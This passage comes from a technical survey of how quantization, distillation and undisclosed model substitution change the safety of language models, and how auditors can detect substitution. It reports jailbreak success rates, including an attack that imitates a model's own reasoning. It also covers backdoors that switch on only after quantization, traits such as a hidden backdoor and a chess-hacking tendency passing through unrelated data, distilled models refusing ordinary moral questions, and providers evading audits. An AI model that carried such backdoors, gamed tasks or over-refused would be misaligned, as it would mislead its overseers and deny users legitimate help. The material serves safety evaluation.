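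However, 8-bit quantization does not guarantee that a model stays as safe as the original. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on an 8-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 succeeded 3.4 to 15.9 points more often than attacks on the original, nearly as large an increase as at 4 bits. Kaya's tests could also have missed small losses. For the 8-bit Llama on jailbreaks, for example, the interval for the change in compliance runs from a 3.8-point decrease to a 1.0-point increase.

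Ferrara's rule that an evaluation covers only the exact artifact tested seems right for refusals in 4-bit copies. The original model's result is a reasonable first guess, but copies vary too much for it to replace a test. Q4_K_M has the best record so far, though that record comes from only a few small models.

Fewer bits usually mean more damage, but the method can matter more than the number of bits. Kharinaev and colleagues made a 2-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B with AQLM, a method that encodes several weights together. The judge rated 89.0% of its replies as safe, compared with 84.4% for a 4-bit copy made with another method, QUIP#.

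Nearly all this evidence comes from small models. The largest model in Kadadekar's study has about 7 billion weights, and the largest in the study by Hua and colleagues has 14 billion. Larger models in the Hua study were not consistently more stable. The results may not apply to a frontier model that a company compresses with its own methods and then tests extensively.

Some evidence on larger models comes from compressing the KV cache instead of the weights. The KV cache is the working memory of the conversation that a model keeps while it writes, and many companies store it in fewer bits to save space. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model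 predicts text, rose by only 3%.

A longer paper with the same main title, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. At 4 bits, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each stayed within half a point of their original rates. At 3 bits, Llama's rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, but at 2 bits it fell to 34.7%. A good result at one bit width therefore doesn't guarantee a good result at a lower one.

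### Repairing a compressed model

Several groups have tried to restore the refusals that compression removes. The simplest repair is to leave the weights that matter most to safe replies unrounded. Chen and colleagues identified these weights, kept them at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. In one of their attack settings, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 30.6% of the time with this method, compared with 37.1% with ordinary AWQ and 29.8% on the original model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) takes a similar approach.

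In another version of their repair, Chen and colleagues train the copy on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the original's reply marked as the better one. This needs no human labels, but it assumes that the original's reply is always better. The method in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) pulls the copy towards the safety-trained original during compression. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes moving the compressed weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

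These repairs may well help, but each one produces another set of weights with its own errors. A developer still has to compare the repaired copy with the original, preferably on requests not used in the repair.

All these audits concern accidental damage. Egashira and colleagues have shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. If a model from an untrusted source behaves like a trusted one at full precision, that is no assurance that it will be safe after quantization.

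## What a distilled model takes over from its teacher

In most experiments so far, distillation has made student models less able to resist harmful requests, even when the teacher resisted them well. A quantized copy is the original model with small rounding errors, which can be enough to stop it from refusing some requests that the original refuses. A distilled student is a separate model that resembles its teacher only as far as training makes it, and that training usually aims to improve mathematics, coding or general helpfulness.

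### Three ways to train a student

Suppose a user asks the teacher and the student how to make a poison. The teacher gives 90% probability to a first token that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a helpful answer. Before training, the student gives them 60% and 40%.

One method is to **match the teacher's probabilities**. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its 60/40 closer to the teacher's 90/10, and does the same at every later token. The usual measure of the gap is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, give half the weight in training to this gap and half to an ordinary term that rewards the student for reproducing a reference answer. The method requires access to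 the teacher's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

Another method is to **imitate the teacher's written answers**. The teacher writes a reply, and training makes each of its tokens more probable in the student. If the teacher refuses a request it had a 10% chance of answering, the training data shows only the refusal. This needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can send the teacher questions can do it.

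The third method, called on-policy distillation, **grades the student's own attempts**. The student writes a reply, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. If the student opens its reply about poison with "Sure", the teacher can assign that token a low probability, which trains the student away from it. A student that only imitates the teacher's text isn't corrected on its own mistakes in this way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) says that Alibaba made Qwen3 8B with a mixture of this method and imitation.

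With all three methods, the student directly learns only how the teacher responds to the training prompts. If none of those prompts is harmful, there is nothing for the teacher to refuse. The student's response to a harmful request then depends on its starting weights and how training on harmless prompts changed them.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion weights, received safety training that its students did not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used 106,000 labelled prompts to train a separate model to tell safe replies from unsafe ones. That model scored R1's reasoning and answers during the second of two stages of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour replies that score well. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher when its external risk controls are running.

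The students started as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples selected from R1's output, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the students had no reinforcement learning and that DeepSeek documents no safety stage for them. Applying R1's safety result to a student would therefore mean relying on training that the student did not receive.

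Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families on five sets of harmful prompts, with and without attacks. The R1 students were among the three most vulnerable families, and under the most effective attacks they did worse than the models they started from. The student built on a 70-billion-weight Llama model was the starkest case. In one attack, the user adds a sentence that imitates the start of a model's private reasoning, as if the model had already decided to help. On the AdvBench benchmark, this attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original Llama and 58.6% against the student.

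Some of that rise may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe, and the original Llama does not write out its reasoning first. Their judge model also sometimes flagged reasoning that ended in a refusal. But for nine reasoning models on a different benchmark, counting the reasoning as well as the answer raised the average success rate of a similar attack only from 8.5% to 11.8%, which is far too little to explain a rise of 50 points.

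Another R1 student resisted this attack better than the model it started from. Li and colleagues found that the stronger version of the attack succeeded 16.1% of the time on Qwen3 8B and 9.0% of the time on a student that DeepSeek later built from that model. When the attacker instead wrote the opening of the model's reply, the rates were nearly equal, at 36.5% and 37.3%. DeepSeek's distillation therefore had very different effects on different starting models.

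There is good evidence that most students became less safe than their starting models. But Li and colleagues did not test R1, and DeepSeek based its rating on other tests, so the evidence doesn't show how much less safe the students are than their teacher.

The students seem to have taken over some of R1's habits. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight Llama student a request about identity theft and supplied the first sentence of its reasoning. The student refused all 15 times when that sentence described someone asking the model how to commit the crime, but almost always helped when it described the model trying to work out how someone might do it. The same two sentences had nearly the same effects on a 7-billion-weight Qwen student. The two students started from different companies' models, so their common teacher is a plausible explanation for the similarity. The results also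 show that a small change in wording early in the reasoning can determine whether a student refuses.

### Toxicity, stereotypes and privacy

Distillation can improve one kind of behaviour while making another worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with ordinary chat models from the same families. The table gives the paper's averages for the distilled models, in percent.

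| Behaviour | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity score, told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped replies, general jailbreak | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |
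| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |

In the distilled models, toxicity hardly changed, stereotyping at least doubled and privacy improved. No single shift towards caution or recklessness fits all the results, so a general readiness to refuse doesn't seem to explain the better privacy scores. The distilled models refused nearly a third of ordinary moral questions, but they declined questions about events after their training data ended less often than the chat models did (8.2% against 24.5%). On a set of adversarial prompts, their safety score was 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models.

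The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of distillation. DeepSeek built some of its small Qwen students on models specialised in mathematics, while Kini and colleagues used general chat models as the baseline, so some of the differences may have existed before distillation from R1.

As with quantized copies, a large divergence between a reasoning model's probabilities and the chat model's shows that the model has changed but not whether it has become worse. Kini and colleagues suggest using this divergence as a warning sign. On the toxicity prompts, the 1.5-billion-weight R1 student diverged from the chat model about as much as a model trained by reinforcement learning did (357 against 346), but average toxicity was 20.3% for distilled models and 31.4% for those trained by reinforcement learning.

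### How the starting model shows through

Even a student trained on safe reasoning can fall back on its old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers, most of them themselves distilled from R1. The teachers read a safety policy, reasoned about harmful and harmless requests and wrote replies. The researchers filtered out unsafe replies and trained six students of 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the rest.

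Larger teachers gave safer replies to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Pathmanathan and Huang found a possible explanation. When a student gave an unsafe reply, its token probabilities tended to be closer to those of its starting model than when it gave a safe one, and the two models' internal activity was also more alike.

They then had each student write eight replies to every prompt and kept the one whose internal activity least resembled the starting model's. This cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while picking a reply at random made almost no difference. The method also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. It still worked after a further round of reinforcement learning for safety, so that training had not fully removed the old behaviour either.

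### Learning from safe refusals

Training a student model on a safer model's refusals can make the student less safe, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three open models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, some in languages absent from the training data, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

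| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Unsafe after training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The small rise for Llama could easily be chance, but repeated training runs confirmed the other two rises. In three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, the share of unsafe answers also rose after distillation, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

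Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety partly to o1-mini's many borderline replies, such as a careful discussion of a controversial event or a role-play handled safely. A judge model put about a third of o1-mini's replies in this category. A student that imitates them may learn to engage with dangerous topics without learning where the teacher stops. The last column of the table supports this explanation. Without the borderline replies, two students became safer than before distillation, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it did with them.

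The filter does not seem to have limited the damage merely by shrinking the training set, since the students' mathematics scores fell by roughly as much as before. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives little support to their other proposal, that distillation amplifies the teacher's own weaknesses, because the filter removed replies that were safe but complicated.

### The format of the training prompts

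A student can come to refuse fewer harmful requests even when nothing in its training data is harmful. Budathoki and colleagues trained three small chat models on ordinary instructions, each taught by a larger model from the same family. They varied whether the training prompts used a chat template or plain text. In the final tests, every model received harmful requests formatted with its chat template, as prompts are in normal use.

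Students trained with chat templates complied with more harmful requests on all four benchmarks. Gemma 2 2B's compliance rate on one of them, SORRY-Bench, rose from 16.0% to 51.4%, compared with a rise to only 19.2% when it was trained with plain text. But plain text also led to smaller gains in following instructions, the purpose of the training, and it did not protect every student. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance rate on the HarmBench benchmark still rose from 12.2% to 29.8% with plain text.

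Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and the student different formats. The table shows how often the students complied.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

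The paper concludes that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but I think the figures suggest that the combination of the two matters most. Using the chat template for the student alone did little harm, and the largest losses came when both models used it. For Llama, even using plain text for both models was much worse than using plain text for one and the chat template for the other.

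Most of the damage may not come from the teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the same chat-formatted instructions without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53.2%, slightly above the distilled version's. Qwen2.5 3B did about equally badly on HarmBench with and without a teacher. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher, at 39.8% against 22.5% without. For Gemma and Qwen, further training on harmless material was enough to weaken refusals.

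### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the training data for harmful content will not always reveal what a student is learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5 7B.

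The teacher and student have to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). A likely explanation is that the instruction about cats changes the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes its probabilities for the next number. A student with the same weights can most easily reproduce those probabilities by making a similar internal change, and that change also affects what it says about animals. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would correspond to some other change.

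Several findings fit this explanation. Most of the effect comes from a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and it largely disappears if training skips those positions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal, which is evidence against the text carrying a hidden meaning about cats. The paper treats the teacher as essentially a random network whose quirks the student happens to share. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect grew stronger as small models learned from ordinary text.

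Students can pick up more worrying traits in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it switch to French after a female name. A student learned the rule from number sequences that contained neither names nor French. Another student, trained on 100,000 number sequences, picked up a tendency to hack a chess game. Students can also pick up skills, and one student's accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8%.

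The amount of detail the student gets about the teacher's output seems to matter. In one version of the backdoor experiment, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 highest-scoring tokens at each position and needed 90,000 sequences. Another version trained the student only on the numbers the teacher wrote and used 4.5 million sequences. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but a student that matches probabilities gets far more information from each sequence.

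Testing a student only for the teacher's known trait may miss part of what it has learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes picked up a related colour more strongly than the teacher's favourite. Many experiments also can't distinguish between a student acquiring a preference for something, such as owls, and becoming more likely to mention it.

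It is uncertain how common the effect is outside the laboratory. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If the effect is an artifact of LoRA, as one of these papers claims in its title, students trained in other ways are less likely to be affected. R1 also has a different base model from its Llama and Qwen students, so they are unlikely to have acquired its traits this way. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to train another from the same base.

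### Capabilities that stay behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on a dangerous capability that the teacher still has. Developers sometimes use *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a capability such as knowledge of how to modify viruses. The teacher may then pass a safety test although its weights still contain dangerous knowledge, because unlearning often only hides the capability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

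In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained students on the outputs of models that had been through unlearning. The students started from random weights, so they could learn only what the teacher's outputs revealed. They acquired the teacher's visible behaviour without the capability that unlearning had left hidden in it, and that capability was much harder to bring out by fine-tuning. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also distilled teachers into copies of themselves with random noise added to the weights. More noise removed the capability more thoroughly but required more training to restore the model's other abilities.

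A student trained from scratch by a teacher that has been through unlearning may deserve a better safety result than the teacher. This would not apply to the R1 students, even if R1 had been through unlearning, because they started with weights that Alibaba and Meta had already trained on huge amounts of text. Training on the outputs of a teacher that gave no information about viruses would not remove whatever those weights already contained on the subject.

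### Is a weaker student at least as safe?

A developer might skip testing a student on the grounds that it is less capable than a teacher already judged safe. New York has dropped the clause on distillation from its law, which now covers only the largest models. Such a limit also makes most sense if smaller students are less dangerous.

It is reasonable to argue that a student has no more dangerous capabilities than its teacher if it is worse at everything relevant, but students do not get worse at everything equally. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger) compared distillation with quantization and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Its three distilled students kept 92% to 95% of the original's score on knowledge tests but only 47% to 61% on reasoning. A developer who relied on the fall in reasoning could overlook a danger that depends mostly on knowing facts.

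A distilled model also needs to be compared with the model it was built on, as well as with its teacher. The R1 students are weaker than R1, but DeepSeek reports that they reason better than the original chat versions of the models it built them on. So a finding that the original Llama was too weak to be dangerous would not carry over to its R1 student. DeepSeek also warns that better reasoning makes harmful plans more workable.

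The evidence on refusals mostly goes against the argument. All three of Zhang and colleagues' student models gave unsafe answers more often than their teacher, o1-mini, both before and after distillation. After distillation, Gemma 2 2B's score on school mathematics fell from 60.6% to 53.0%, and its unsafe answers more than quadrupled.

In the comparison by von Rad and colleagues, the distilled students kept 72% to 86% of the original's safety score, which combines refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and willingness to answer harmless questions. The 4-bit AWQ copies kept 93% and 98%. Across 17 compressed models of all kinds, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, but there is no sign that losing ability makes a model safer or that retaining ability preserves safety.

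A model's size is a poor guide to how it responds to an attack. Li and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in several families, including the models distilled from R1, although the reverse was true of Google's Gemma.

A student that refuses fewer harmful requests than its teacher may still do less damage if it is less capable. Suppose each model gets 1,000 requests about nerve agents. The teacher answers 100 and half of its answers would work, while the student answers 200 and a tenth of its answers would work. The student then gives 20 working answers and the teacher 50. The result would probably be different for threatening letters, because even a weak model can write one. If the models answer the same numbers of requests as before, and 95% of the teacher's letters and 90% of the student's are usable, the teacher produces 95 usable letters and the student 180.

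The argument is even weaker for propensities. A model needs little skill to stereotype people or flatter a user. Under neutral instructions, the distilled models in Kini and colleagues' tests gave stereotyped replies about twice as often as the chat models. A student's lower ability may limit how much harm it can do by deceiving someone, but it isn't evidence that the student is less inclined to deceive.

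## Renamed models and undisclosed substitutes

A model's name is a poor guide to which safety results apply to it. Companies sometimes sell the same weights under two names, so someone who goes by names alone could overlook a result that applies to both products. Companies also sometimes serve different weights under one name, in which case that person could rely on a result for a model other than the one answering their requests.

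### Three kinds of sameness

Two services may run the same weights, have the same output distribution or be equally safe. Their output distributions are the same if, for every prompt, both give each possible reply with the same probability. These three claims are separate, because services with the same weights can have different output distributions, and services with the same output distribution may not be equally safe.

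The same weights can produce different outputs when the system prompt changes. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, put hidden jailbreaks into the system prompts of two open models. The replies changed so much that statistical tests easily detected the difference.

Services with the same outputs can still differ in safety. A company's website and a downloaded copy of the same open model can give identical replies, but anyone with the file can fine-tune the refusals away. In a milder example, from the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic stores conversations with its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but for now lets some customers use Fable 5.2 without storage. Customers get the same replies either way, but Anthropic can look back for patterns of misuse only in the stored conversations.

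Finally, two models with different weights can be about equally safe. Linguists rated almost the same share of replies as safe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its 4-bit QUIK copy.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same weights, but someone who asks Fable a question may get an answer from a third model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts to distill the model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the newest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app tells the user. In the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests, Anthropic blocks a flagged request unless the developer has chosen a fallback.

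Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for some purposes and Fable 5 for others. The table sorts the main results by what they describe.

| Result | What it describes | Does it hold for both? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in hacking, biology and chemistry | The weights | Yes, as an upper limit, but Fable's filters block much of it |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Mainly the weights | Probably |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads | Mainly the weights | Probably; Anthropic extends Mythos 5's result to Fable 5 |
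| How hard the cybersecurity filters are to break | Fable's filters | No |
| Replies about suicide and self-harm | The weights and the system prompt | Only with the same system prompt |
| Overall risk from misaligned actions | The weights and who uses them | No |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its claude.ai website. A company that builds a product through the API writes its own system prompt, so it uses the same weights without the fix. Fable's wider release also creates two new routes to harm, because a misaligned model could undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions within major governments. Anthropic still judged the overall risk low.

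The EU code says that a comparison must use a single version of a model. That rule makes sense here because Mythos's test scores and Fable's filters belong to different versions.

Some results published under the name Mythos 5 came from different weights. Anthropic ran its red-teaming for biological and chemical weapons, along with several related tests, on an earlier version without the safeguards that make the model refuse. Anthropic expected the final version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, which is a reasonable assumption, but it did not directly compare the two versions.

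Results about the deployed system can go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the system card on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later, partly because it had changed how Fable's safeguard on AI development worked. The revision also corrected several charts that had labelled Fable's results as Mythos's. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology filters to block far fewer harmless requests, so results from an early over-refusal test would no longer apply to the product.

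Anthropic kept the arrangement for the 5.2 release in November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model, and they scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Flagged cybersecurity requests now usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Anyone assessing how well Fable 5.2 resists misuse therefore needs safety results for three models and for the filters that choose between them.

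Anthropic also lists some of Mythos 5.2's scores in the Fable 5.2 column of its comparison table, including 76.3% on a cybersecurity test. It labels each of these scores, but a reader who missed the label would think Fable had scored 76.3% with its filters on.

### Another developer's model under a new name

A company that sells an open model under its own brand can reuse results about the weights if it doesn't change them. Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 samples of code. After one pass through the data (42 small updates to the weights), more than half the time a statistical test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so the company should retest them after fine-tuning.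 It also needs to test its own system prompt and filters.

If a seller hides which model it is serving, customers can't look up that model's safety results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the services failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Its customers would learn nothing about the model they were using from OpenAI's safety results for GPT-5, and they would have no reason to look up GLM-4-9B. A seller that disguises a model also has little reason to publish safety tests of it.

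### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

Asking a service which model it runs is an unreliable check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models' answers usually gave the right family and developer but rarely the right size or precision. A system prompt could also make other companies' models answer that they were Llama.

A better check is to compare the service's replies with those of a trusted copy. In Gao and colleagues' method, the auditor sends each prompt several times to both. The auditor then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If the models are the same, a reply from the service should match a trusted reply about as well as two trusted replies match each other. Apart from scaling, the test statistic is

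average match within the trusted replies + average match within the service's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets.

Suppose two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's replies match at 14, and a trusted reply and a service reply match at 10. The statistic, which estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To see how often chance would produce a value of 6 or more, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

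Gao and colleagues first tested the method on changes they made themselves, such as quantization and watermarking (adding a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the method had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of them produced outputs that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

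All of Together AI's services passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. The tested services may not have been quantized, or the change may have been too small to detect. Liang disclosed that he is a co-founder of Together AI.

### Quantized substitutes

The same test had much less power than the median of 77.4% when Cai and colleagues applied it to smaller models. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 5%, even when an 8-bit copy answered every request. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text from four models and text from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmarks didn't help detect the copies either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

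Zhu and colleagues' method, the *rank-based uniformity test*, needs only one reply from the service to each prompt. The auditor generates 100 replies to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then scores these and the service's reply by how unexpected their words are. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. If its scores fall near one end too often across many prompts, the service is probably running something else.

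One audit takes 100 requests to the service and 10,000 replies from the trusted copy, so the auditor needs the model's weights and a computer that can run them. The prompts can come from ordinary conversations, which makes the audit harder to spot.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0% to 100% and averaged the statistical power across that range. An average near 1 means the test detects even occasional substitution, while 0.05 is no better than the false-alarm rate. Both methods in the table had 100 requests to the service.

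| Substitute | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Neither test detected 8-bit copies well. This matters less for refusals, because most 8-bit copies refuse about as often as their originals. Both tests were best at detecting the hidden jailbreaks, which are far more dangerous.

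### Occasional substitutes

A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with larger models, an 8-bit copy that answered 20% of requests was practically undetectable with Gao and colleagues' test.

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, IRIS, for this problem. The auditor asks the service for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 zeros and ones. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each model has its own biases. With little reasoning, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its digit strings with 274. IRIS trains a classifier on strings from known models and uses it to count *tells*, which are replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. Other fingerprinting methods use the pattern of which test questions a model gets right and wrong, and item response theory can describe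 that pattern.

The share of tells also gives an estimate of how many requests went to the substitute. Suppose 5% of the advertised model's replies are tells, compared with 65% of the substitute's, and the auditor finds tells in 23% of the service's replies. The estimated share is

(0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05) = 0.30, or 30%.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures they made from the replies of 17 models. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time and raised a false alarm 1.7% of the time. It detected a 10% substitution only 30% of the time. These averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart in a preliminary check. Many of those pairs were closely related models, and a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed. IRIS detected a 30% substitution at least 95% of the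 time for only about half of all 272 pairs.

IRIS did better than the other methods on some quantized copies. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 0.6B, 35% of replies were tells, and for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3 4B, all were. When the researchers compared two sets of replies from the same 16-bit model, at most 3% were tells. A model asked for random digits has many almost equally good options, so a small rounding error can probably change its choice more easily than in ordinary prose.

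### Differences that don't matter for safety

A significant difference between a service and a trusted copy may have nothing to do with safety. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

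Small technical differences are also very common. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same open model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs of providers apart. In one case, both companies advertised the same 8-bit precision. If nearly every provider differs detectably from the next, a difference from the original model is weak evidence that a provider's version is less safe.

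The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide either. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on programming tasks. The link could be weaker for refusals, which they did not measure, because a watermark changes the wording of many replies while losing refusals changes only a few.

These tests can also miss differences that do matter. Prompts that ask for Wikipedia text or random digits may reveal little about how a model responds to questions about nerve agents. IRIS is designed to ignore moderate changes in temperature because they don't save the provider money, but Prasad and Pal found that temperature was often a bigger safety risk than quantization.

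An auditor who cares about refusals can compare refusal rates instead. If replies are compared only by whether a judge labels them as refusals or answers, Gao and colleagues' statistic measures the gap between the two refusal rates. To show that the rates are close enough, the auditor again needs an equivalence margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, that could take thousands of requests, compared with 80 to 250 for a typical identity check.

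### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that recognises an audit can send the auditor's requests to the advertised model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. A pass then says almost nothing about the service that ordinary customers get. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider substitutes models, and uses a test that catches 85% of substitutions and has a 1.7% false-alarm rate. After a pass, the probability of substitution falls to

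(0.10 × 0.15)/(0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.983) ≈ 0.017, or about 2%.

The probability falls only to about 6% if half of the dishonest providers recognise the test, and stays at 10% if all of them do.

Requests for random strings are easy to recognise. A simple classifier built by Zhang and colleagues caught all 13 plainly worded requests and three of four reworded versions. Another filter looked for replies containing only zeros and ones. It failed when the auditor asked for the digits inside a line of a device log, and IRIS could still identify the model from those replies. An auditor can keep inventing disguises, but Zhang and colleagues accept that a provider able to understand the purpose of a request is still an unsolved threat. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts, which are harder to spot, but they didn't test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

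Direct safety tests have the same weakness. Many of the harmful requests in these tests are public, so a provider could recognize them and send them to the safer model. An auditor should therefore write new requests and send them from ordinary customer accounts.

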